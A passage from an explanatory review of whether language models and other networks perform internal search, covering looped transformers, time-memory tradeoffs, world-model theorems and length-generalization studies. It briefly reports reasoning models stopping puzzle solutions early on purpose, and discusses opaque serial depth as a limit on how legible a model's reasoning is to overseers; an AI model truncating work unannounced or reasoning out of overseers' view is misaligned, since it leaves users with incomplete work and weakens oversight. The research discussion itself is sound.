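People often solve sudoku, KenKen and the Tower of London by trying something, seeing where it leads and undoing it. Astra's horizons on these puzzles are far shorter than its horizon in mathematics, where recognizing the right method can replace many steps. This is what we would expect if a pass has a lot of room for recall and parallel work but little for a long serial search. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove it. Adding 500 counting tokens as filler still raised Astra's accuracy in mathematics by about 12 points.

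### Depth without writing

A change in architecture may be one reason for Astra's progress. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that part of Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company had limited its use of this method to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses loops but notes that OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it.

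Two openly available models add depth by running their layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, for 44 in all, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192. Researchers call one measure of this depth opaque serial depth. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes it as the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as written text. Pachocki said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

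A factor of two seems too small to explain such a large improvement. Subramani suggests that looping may help more than the extra depth alone would, because a result from a late layer can return to the early layers, where the model may look up the next fact. A text token would carry back much less information. Raschka attributes most of Astra's general performance to better training and data.

A transformer that loops its layers a fixed number of times is still in TC⁰, because its total depth is fixed, even at 192 layers. In some designs, the model sets the number of loops for each token, up to a maximum. If that maximum could grow with the length of the problem, the TC⁰ limit would no longer apply, and the network could run a long serial search without writing any of it down.

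## Which tasks cannot be solved without search

Computer scientists call the information that a program has before a problem arrives "advice". A network's parameters, which are set in training, are its advice. Advice can contain anything, including the results of calculations that took years. So even if people and engines search when they do a task, a network might not need to. A proof that a task requires search would have to show that no network of realistic size could have advice that makes search unnecessary.

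### Trading storage for computation

Cryptographers have measured how far advice can replace computation, because an attacker can prepare before intercepting a message. Let *f* be a permutation of *N* values, meaning a function that gives each value its own output among the same *N* values. The attacker sees an output *y* and wants the input *x* for which f(x) = y. Trying every input takes up to *N* evaluations of *f* and no storage, while a full table takes *N* rows and no evaluations. In 1980 the cryptographer Martin Hellman found a method that covers everything in between. With *S* stored entries and *T* evaluations, and ignoring lower-order factors, it works whenever

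S · T ≥ N

*Time space tradeoffs for attacks against one-way functions and PRGs* (De, Trevisan and Tulsiani, 2010) explains the method with a permutation that forms a single cycle, so that applying *f* repeatedly passes through every value before returning to the start. Suppose the cycle has 100 values, and a table lists every tenth value along with the one ten places before it. To find the value that *f* turns into the one at position 37, the program applies *f* three times and reaches position 40, which is in the table. It then jumps back to position 30 and applies *f* six more times to reach the answer at position 36. This takes nine evaluations and a table of ten rows. Making the table takes about 100 evaluations, but the attacker has to do that only once.

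The computer scientist Andrew Yao proved that no program can do much better on random permutations if it treats *f* as a black box that it can evaluate but not analyze. De and colleagues proved a similar bound for programs that succeed on only a fraction ε of the inputs. For some permutations, such a program needs S · T to be at least about εN. This holds whatever the program stores about *f* and however much other computation it does, because T counts only evaluations of *f*.

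A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The table shows what the model could achieve by using all of this storage to invert one permutation. Hellman's method is less efficient than the bound here mainly because each row of its stored table takes many bits.

| Length of input | Possible inputs | Evaluations by Hellman's method | Minimum from the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
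| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 6 | None |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 9 million | About 70,000 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 5 × 10²⁷ | About 2 × 10²⁵ |

At 40 bits, advice can replace almost all of the computation, but at 128 bits it hardly helps. One forward pass of such a model takes about two trillion arithmetic operations, so even if each evaluation of *f* took a single operation, the model could invert only about one 128-bit input in ten trillion. At 60 bits, the model would have to do a lot of computation, but the total might fit in one forward pass. But Hellman's method applies *f* repeatedly in sequence, so it would need far more serial steps than a forward pass has.

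These figures depend on several assumptions, most importantly that the function is a black box. Real functions have formulas, and some are trivial to invert at any length, such as a permutation that adds 1 to its input. The bound also ignores constants and lower-order factors, which matter little at 128 bits but could change the 60-bit figure a great deal. It applies only to permutations. When several inputs can share an output, the best known methods gain less from storage. For a random function, Hellman's method needs T · S² to be at least about N², so it beats brute force only when *S* is larger than the square root of *N*. *The Function-Inversion Problem* estimates that the best known attack of this kind on AES-128, a widely used encryption standard, needs both storage and time of about 2⁸⁶, whereas Yao's bound would allow 2⁶⁴. Improvements to Hellman's method have mostly been practical.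 Oechslin (2003), in *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, halved the number of calculations in an attack, which is useful to an attacker but makes little difference to what a network can store.

### Networks of polynomial size

Another bound uses the class P/poly, which contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with a polynomial amount of advice. The advice may depend on the length of the input but not on its contents. Equivalently, these are the problems that circuits can solve with a separate circuit for each input length, if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. Networks whose size grows this way can solve only problems in P/poly, however they got their parameters. Unlike the TC⁰ bound, this one lets the networks become deeper as problems get longer, and it also covers written reasoning of polynomial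 length.

The Karp–Lipton theorem implies that if polynomial-size circuits could solve SAT, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy sorts problems by how often the question alternates between "there is" and "for every". SAT is at the first level because the question is whether there is a choice of true and false that satisfies a formula. A second-level question might be whether there is a move for White that wins against every reply, and each higher level adds another alternation. A collapse would mean that any question with a fixed number of alternations could be rewritten as a second-level question. Most theorists think a collapse is very unlikely. If they are right, no family of polynomial-size networks, however it is trained, can solve every instance of SAT or of any other NP-hard problem.

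A network that does well on such problems isn't necessarily searching. The theorem applies equally to networks that search, so hardness of this kind is a reason to expect failures on some instances whatever mechanism the network uses.

The theorem also concerns only the worst cases. A network that solved every instance but one at each length would still not count as solving the problem. Typical instances may be easy. A formula with 100 variables and 100 randomly chosen clauses of three variables each is almost certainly satisfiable, so a predictor that always answers "yes" will almost always be right. The instances in a training text are also unusual because somebody has often solved them already. Mathematicians publish theorems they were able to prove, and schedulers print timetables they were able to make.

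Even when a network must be correct on every input of a given length, the smallest such network might not search. The standard way to turn a program into a circuit uses about t² gates for *t* steps of computation, while a lookup table of answers for *n*-bit inputs needs 2ⁿ rows. For 40-bit inputs, the circuit and the table are about the same size if the search takes a million steps, and the table is smaller if the search takes longer. A task can therefore force a network of limited size to search only if the search fits in the network, the table doesn't, and no other method that fits gives the answers.

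### From a hard task to a general search

A hard task requires general-purpose search only if it requires a lot of computation after the problem arrives, that computation has to compare candidates, and the same machinery has to work on very different problems. People arguing about predictors often show that the first condition holds and assume the other two.

Hellman's method shows that a program can make the evaluations that the lower bound counts without searching. In the cycle of 100 values, the program computed its way through positions 38, 39 and 40 and then from 30 to 36. It followed a path to a known destination and never compared one possible answer with another.

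Yudkowsky's list of hashes and texts comes closest to requiring a search. For a well-designed hash function, the best known general method of recovering the text is to guess a text, hash it and compare the result with the given hash, which is search in the sense used here. If the text is a password of six lowercase letters, there are about 309 million possibilities. Nobody has proved that the common hash functions have no shortcut. Even if they have none, a network that inverted hashes this way would have a very narrow ability. It would accept any hash as its goal, but it couldn't use the same machinery to plan a journey.

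A list that always uses the same hash function gives no reason to expect general-purpose search in the network that predicts it. That would change if the prompt could describe any function. Planning a route and searching for a proof of limited length can both be stated as finding an input that makes a checking program answer "yes". A network that could find such inputs for most short programs would have something close to general-purpose search.

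It is less clear whether factoring requires search. The obvious method divides the number by one prime after another, and for 8633 it succeeds on the 24th try, at 89. But once a number is written as the difference of two squares, it can be factored immediately, because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). The first square above 8633 is 93² = 8649, and 8649 − 8633 = 16 = 4². So the factors are 93 − 4 = 89 and 93 + 4 = 97. The fastest published methods for large numbers on ordinary computers develop this idea. They collect many numbers with only small prime factors and combine them by solving a large system of linear equations. Collecting the numbers involves trial and error, but solving the equations doesn't. A network that factored well would therefore be mixing search and algebra. Nobody has proved that factoring requires a lot of computation, either.

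Predicting the output of a program can take a lot of computation without any search. Suppose a web page shows a program that starts from 27 and repeatedly halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The page then gives the number of steps, which is 111. Nobody knows a general formula for this count, so unless the predictor has memorized the answer, it probably has to carry out the steps. Each number has exactly one successor, so there are no alternatives to search through.

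The program on the page could also be a chess engine. A network that executed it faithfully would be carrying out a search, but the engine's programmer would have supplied the procedure, much as when a model follows a factoring recipe in its written working. An internal interpreter that could run any program would be extremely general, and it would search only when the program did.

### Leaving the hard token uncertain

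All of these arguments assume that the network succeeds, but a predictor doesn't have to. If it can't work out a random 128-bit string, it can spread its probability evenly over the possibilities, for a loss of 128 × ln 2, or about 89 nats. If such a string appears once in every billion tokens, this raises the average loss by about 0.00000009 nats per token. The same network can still predict the layout of the page, the length of the string and the ordinary text around it.

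In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky also describes a person who makes up nonsense words, beginning "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa". He asks the reader to imagine a mind that gives the next word, "mongo", a probability of 20%. That mind would know a remarkable amount about the speaker, and its loss on the word would be only 1.6. A predictor that gave the word a probability of one in a million wouldn't need that knowledge, but its loss would be 13.8. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he isn't claiming that GPTs have reached this level. The example assumes that the mind succeeds and describes what success would take.

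A task therefore requires search only if the system succeeds at it, and we have to measure whether a particular network does. If a network correctly recovered thousands of fresh 60-bit inputs to a function with no known shortcut, the time-memory bound would be good evidence that it was doing a lot of computation on each one. The fact that such inputs appear in the training text is not evidence that the network can recover any of them.

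### Unfamiliar problems

The case for general-purpose search has to rest on breadth. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis argued that the world favors general-purpose search because agents often face new circumstances, for which they can't have memorized even a nearly right response. If failure is fatal, this puts direct pressure on them to become general. Ruthenis thought the pressure would be stronger on agents selected to do well in entirely new environments, and suspected that human intelligence arose this way. He saw something similar in machine learning, where developers avoid repeating training examples. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this point.

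The argument is good against stored answers but weaker against the other alternatives, because many methods work on new problems without comparing candidates. Llama3-8B's arithmetic rules give correct answers to sums it has never seen, and TabPFN makes predictions from new tables of data. These methods would fail only if a problem were new in its structure as well as its numbers. A predictor is also under much less pressure than Ruthenis describes, since failing on one unfamiliar passage only slightly increases its loss.

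People disagree about what solving an unfamiliar problem involves. Oliver Sourbut described how a person might use matrix inversion to fit a line to data. The person notices the relevant features of the problem, remembers matrix inversion, judges that it will work, and applies it. With enough practice, the first method that comes to mind is the right one. But if the data had too many dimensions for the method to be practical, the person could reject it and think of another. Sourbut counts this evaluation of proposals as search, even when there is only one proposal. A network that had learned only to recognize the problem and apply the method would behave like this person on every problem where the first proposal works. Another reader suggested testing whether a system can produce new heuristics when it needs them or only reuses a few that it already has.

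### What general competence implies about a world model

A more formal argument from breadth starts from an agent that can pursue many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that such an agent must have learned how its environment works. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
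- The agent sees the full state and always chooses the same action in the same situation.
- A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem shows that an observer who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

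|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle 101 subgoals, the estimate is off by at most 0.07. It gets more accurate as the agent improves or handles longer goals.

The proof relies on a series of bets offered to the agent. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. Its goal is to push the door ten times and have it open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and its first action commits it to one of these results. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A robot that chooses well will therefore switch from "more than" to "at most" when *r* reaches 7, and an observer who has never seen the door can infer from this that it opens about 70% of the time. If the robot sometimes chooses badly, the switch may come a little early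 or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

This works only for agents that can pursue goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that the choices of an agent whose goals concern only the next state reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed.

One experiment tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

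*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea behind this theorem to the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is usually summarized as showing that every good regulator of a system must be a model of the system. Richens and colleagues object that even a policy of taking the same action in every state qualifies as a model under the 1970 theorem. Their own result is stronger because it recovers the actual probabilities.

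Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, later extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because if an agent chose its side of every bet by flipping a coin, its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that an agent that doesn't act at random needs to be competent only at goals that offer a choice between two sequences, a far smaller set of simpler goals.

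Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that the agent do well on average. He also found a limit to what simple bets can reveal when the agent can't see everything. An agent that thinks an event has a 60% chance and one that thinks it has a 90% chance will both bet on it, so a single yes-or-no bet can't tell them apart. Letting each agent choose between that bet and lotteries with various known odds can, because the first agent will prefer a lottery with a 70% chance of winning and the second won't. He emphasizes that an agent needs to represent only the distinctions that its tasks test.

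In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question how many agents meet the original requirement. They proved that if an agent of a certain simple type is less than optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very long one, on which it falls short. For example, if an agent is 99% as good as possible at one step, and a goal requires that step 69 times in a row, its chance of success is less than half the best possible. Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time, testing the agent on goals that depend only on that transition. But their procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can confirm an agent's knowledge only where that probability is already known.

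### From a world model to a planner

None of these theorems shows that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it. Block's argument applies here, because a table listing the best action for every situation and goal would also satisfy the theorem. The observer could recover the door's probability from the table's entries, even though the table would neither simulate the door nor compare plans. Whoever filled in the table would have needed that probability, and so would any training process that produced a network with the same behavior.

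The goals in the proofs also require very little planning. Cifuentes points out that after the first choice, an agent in his version can succeed by moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually make the required attempts. It only has to work out which side of the bet is more likely to win. He notes that his result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

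A world model and a search can be separate in practice too. The rules of chess are a perfect model of how positions change, but a beginner who knows them all may still play terribly. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents that can carry out instructions given in language must contain at least a partial world model. In their robotics system, however, a language model predicts the result of each action, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to choose. They also tested the search on a task of stacking three blocks, with a perfect simulator in place of the language model. Every prediction was then correct, but the search failed badly when the component that suggested which actions were possible made mistakes.

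A world model is also less surprising in a predictor than in an agent. A network that predicts chess games has to represent how the pieces move, because otherwise it would often give high probability to illegal moves. It is still uncertain whether the network uses this representation to compare lines of play.

To prove that a system plans, a theorem would have to limit the system's size and running time, which would exclude such tables. The time-memory bounds include those limits but apply to a single function. The world-model theorems cover many goals without limiting size or running time. Altair's team hopes to prove a theorem that covers many goals and includes the limits.

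## Length and compositional generalization as tests for learned algorithms

Until someone proves such a theorem, the simplest way to find out whether a network has learned a general method is to test it on problems unlike those it trained on. A child who learned long multiplication on three-digit numbers can use the same steps to multiply twelve-digit numbers, which a child who memorized a list of products can't do. Length generalization means solving problems longer than any in training, and compositional generalization means solving problems that combine parts seen in training in new ways. A network that has learned an algorithm should do both, while one that relies on stored patterns should fail on cases those patterns don't cover.

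### Gradual decay and sudden collapse

A network can also fail a long problem because it runs a correct algorithm imperfectly. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all *N* steps right with probability p^N. At 99% per step, a network running the same algorithm gets every step right 90% of the time on a 10-step problem, 37% on a 100-step problem, and less than 1% on a 500-step problem.

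Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, point out that if the error rate per step is constant, the logarithm of accuracy falls linearly with the number of operations. A model that solves 99% of 20-step problems would then solve about 95% of 100-step problems. If it instead solves none of the 25-step problems, occasional slips can't be the reason. It may have relied on stored patterns that don't cover longer problems, or it may have an algorithm that has hit some limit, such as the number of layers.

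### "Faith and Fate" and multiplication since 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known use of these tests on language models, tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of problem: multiplication, logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to make their sum as large as possible. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. Accuracy on all three tasks fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

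The team then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but it failed on larger ones. The result was the same when the team trained it on worked solutions, and when they spent $50,000 on about 60 passes through the data to see whether a general method would eventually appear.

To explain the successes, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph. The graph for 7 × 49 contains the digits, the partial products 63 and 28, the carry and the answer, 343, with arrows from each value to the values computed from it. They found that the whole calculation leading to a value had appeared in the training data much more often for problems the model got right. They concluded that the models match pieces of a calculation to pieces seen in training and string them together, without learning the general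 procedure. In one set of larger products, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed written work with at least one mistake, so the model can't have been relying entirely on that work.

The matching analysis shows only a correlation. A network that ran an algorithm imperfectly would also be more accurate on the steps it saw most often in training. GPT-3's sharp failure on larger problems is stronger evidence that it had not learned a procedure that works at every size.

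Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors must accumulate in any model of this kind. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and let *c* be the chance that a wrong intermediate result becomes right again. Over many steps, accuracy can't stay above

c / (c + ε)

They assumed that *c* is tiny because a model would recover from an error only by luck. With ε at 1% and *c* at 0.01%, the limit on accuracy is about 1%. But if a model rereads its work and catches a fifth of its mistakes at each step, the limit is about 95%. The argument therefore depends on models not checking their work, but reasoning models now do check theirs.

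A model's accuracy at multiplication now depends mainly on whether it can write out its work. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

| Model | With maximal reasoning | With minimal or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 63.6% | 20.2% |
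| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.2% | 20.6% |

Models still become less accurate as numbers get longer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy on numbers of up to eight digits, but every model failed at 15 digits. Balter and colleagues measured difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits. Accuracy was often close to zero once this product passed 100, the value for two five-digit numbers without zeros. The researchers fitted smooth curves to their results, so the curves alone can't show whether accuracy fell gradually or collapsed.

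GPT-6 Astra's results showed that logic puzzles are still hard without written reasoning. A model that can use tools doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself, and *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) notes that commercial models often use tools for large calculations. In those cases, a correct answer shows that the model recognized a multiplication problem, but not that it had learned to multiply.

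Researchers can learn about a model's method from the errors it makes when it answers without written steps. Bolton and colleagues had five small models answer 16,991 multiplication problems this way. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, gave wrong answers that were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This fits the partial rules that other researchers found inside models doing arithmetic, but models from the Llama and Gemma families did not show this parity pattern.

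*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on multiplication. The small models did clearly better on products that appeared in a text corpus. In larger models, accuracy depended less on whether the product appeared there, carrying reduced accuracy more, and more of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, up to 100. People make such mistakes in long multiplication, so the paper takes this as indirect evidence that larger models rely more on an algorithm and less on memory.

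Multiplication is hard to learn partly because each digit can depend on many others. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let a_i and b_j be the digits of the two numbers. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) writes digit *k* of the answer as

c_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) mod 10, where s_k = Σ a_i b_j over all i + j = k

and r_k, the carry, is (s_k + r_{k−1})/10 rounded down. For 47 × 36, s₀ is 7 × 6 = 42, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 4. Next, s₁ is 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 45, and adding the carry gives 49, so the tens digit is 9. A standard fine-tuned transformer failed to bring together all the products it needed. Another succeeded after training on written steps that were gradually taken away. The failure of ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that a transformer can't hold the algorithm.

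A model may even fail a test when it has already learned the algorithm. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained transformers on multiplication problems, only 10% or 25% of which included the working. When the models always chose the most probable next token, their accuracy was close to zero because they usually gave the answer without any working. Reinforcement learning raised it to 100%. The predictor had already learned to imitate both kinds of text, but the first test mostly measured its answers without working.

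### Which algorithms transformers extend

Transformers do extend some algorithms to longer inputs. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict which ones. They used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do, and restricted it to operations that seem easy to learn. The restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops. It can compare two positions in the text or move to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Their conjecture is that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

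- One transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can express the solution.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them.

The experimental results matched the conjecture. A network trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect on sequences of 100. Networks also handled longer inputs than they were trained on when sorting, finding the most common symbol, and copying text without repeated symbols. But they did no better than chance on addition, or on deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, when the problem was five or more tokens longer than in training. Variety in training lengths also mattered, as networks that learned to count from sequences of a single length didn't generalize to longer ones at all.

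Zhou and colleagues made addition work by changing its format. They labeled the digits, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7, and had the network write the answer starting from the last digit. Each carry then depends on digits that the network has just read or written. Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible chains of carries. Networks that wrote the answer in the usual order failed on long chains until the team added chains of every length to the training data. Writing a running tally also made the odd-or-even task work, but a badly chosen set of written steps made it harder to find the most common symbol.

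Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained networks contain anything like the RASP-L program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large network starts out with many computations mixed together.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They used a similar language, C-RASP, whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and then add, subtract or compare the counts. To check whether a string contains "ab", for example, a program marks every *b* that comes right after an *a*, counts the marks and tests whether there is at least one.

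The theorem concerns an idealized form of training. For each length *n*, the learner considers all transformers that are correct on every input of up to *n*/2 tokens and picks one that is nearly as simple as possible, with few layers, small parameters and little purely position-based attention to distant tokens. If a C-RASP program can solve the task, then for all large enough *n* the chosen transformer is also correct on inputs of up to *n* tokens.

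Huang and colleagues also proved that some tasks are outside this class. Suppose Alice has the first half of a text and Bob has the second. For any task in the class, Alice can send Bob a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, and he can then finish the computation. To check that his half is an exact copy of hers, he would need her entire half, which is too long for such a message. Copying arbitrary text is therefore outside the class, and so is adding numbers of any length.

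In experiments with 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 sets of strings, the team trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. The networks succeeded where a C-RASP program existed and had trouble where none did. They failed to generalize to longer strings on one task that looks trivial, which was to decide whether the last letter other than *e* in a string of *a*s, *b*s and *e*s is a *b*. Every task is in TC⁰, including those the networks failed, so *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) is right to call C-RASP the finer guide. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found the same pattern after training on up to 200 tokens and testing on up to 500.

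The theorem leaves open how long the training inputs have to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no program can calculate a sufficient length for every C-RASP task. Such a program would let us decide whether any two C-RASP programs always agree, by testing them on every input up to that length, and no general method can decide this. For a smaller class, which matches transformers with a fixed number of bits of precision, a sufficient length exists but can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

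These bounds seem too pessimistic, since networks trained on fairly short inputs often handle longer ones. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gets a much smaller, polynomial bound by measuring the length of inputs after compressing their repetitions, so that "ab" written 50 times counts as short. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension of C-RASP with similar guarantees when the vocabulary grows as well. All of these results assume idealized training. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) lists bounds for gradient-based training as a major task for future work.

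### Shortcuts and position encodings

A network can also fail on longer inputs because it learned an algorithm that works only up to some length. Suppose each press of a button switches a light on or off, and a text records whether someone pressed it at each moment. Going through the text one moment at a time is the obvious way to tell whether the light is on. A faster way is to combine neighboring moments in pairs, since two presses cancel out, then combine the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. This takes only ten rounds for 1,024 moments.

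The light is a simple example of a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one by one and updates its state. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows that such shortcuts are very common, that some of them need no extra layers as the text gets longer, and that gradient descent finds them. But a network with ten layers of pairing can't handle 5,000 moments, so it would fail suddenly on long texts even though it had calculated every answer in training rather than memorizing any. Dziri and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that learned shortcuts do badly outside the training distribution.

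Length generalization also depends on how a network represents positions. Many transformers learn a separate vector for each position, so if training stops at position 50, the vector for position 120 never gets trained. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by placing short examples at random positions in a longer window, as did Huang and colleagues. Other transformers have no position vectors and get information about order only from the restriction that each token can attend only to the tokens before it. Huang and colleagues found that these networks generalized to longer inputs on tasks whose C-RASP programs don't use positions. The networks had no guarantee of doing so when deciding whether a string of identical letters has an even length, a task that is easy for a network whose position vectors alternate between odd and even.

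More serial steps can also help. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trained transformers that ran more loops for longer problems. They generalized to longer inputs better than the standard designs did on copying, addition and the odd-or-even task.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A team at Apple applied the same kind of test to models that write out their reasoning. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

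- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of *N* disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap two rows of *N* checkers. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take *N* actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
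- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the last two could use up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but beyond some puzzle size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

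Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. Long solutions could exceed the output limit, and some models stopped early on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the team counted those cases as failures. Also, a model that is right on 99.9% of tokens will almost never write 10,000 in a row without a mistake. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

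The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct, and the Apple team dropped those cases. But the models had already mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The output limit explains less of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. By Lawsen's own estimate, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, but the models failed at seven to nine. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first illegal or wrong move on the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, came at about move 40. A model that had only stopped early would not have made a wrong move. They also repeated the tests with DeepSeek-R1 always choosing its most probable token, so that random choices couldn't cause mistakes. Its performance still collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with random choices.

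A constant error rate doesn't fit the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet either. It was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 95% accuracy over 31 moves, the same error rate per move would give about 66% over the 255 moves needed for eight disks, but its accuracy with eight was close to zero. It also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. So its accuracy on each move depended on the size of the whole puzzle, which shouldn't happen when a program follows a simple recursive algorithm.

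The two sides tested different abilities. A model can write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi because the puzzle is a standard textbook exercise, and still be unable to carry out the program reliably step by step. Shojaee and colleagues tried to avoid this familiarity by giving models the algorithm for Checker Jumping, but that didn't help either. Their results are good evidence that these models execute algorithms unreliably, but all of the models are older than GPT-5, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed aren't a guide to current models.

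### Chess outside the training distribution

Researchers can also test a network on positions or rules that were absent from training, rather than on longer problems. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move. They removed from the training data every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. The network's only input was the current position, and nothing prevented it from outputting an illegal move.

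The chess model made legal moves in more than 97% of cases on the kinds of positions excluded from its training data. When it made one of its few illegal moves on unfamiliar puzzles, it moved a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. Even on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play two variants of chess. Chess960 shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The tournament opponents were five weakened versions of Stockfish or, for Horde, of a related engine.

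| Game | Legal moves | Place among six players | Rating on Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 1178 |

The network was weaker at Chess960 than at ordinary chess against engines, but did about equally well at both against opponents on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also lose the benefit of memorized openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. Ruoss and colleagues saw a larger drop with a small version of their chess network, which was rated 2054 in ordinary blitz and 1539 in Chess960 against programs.

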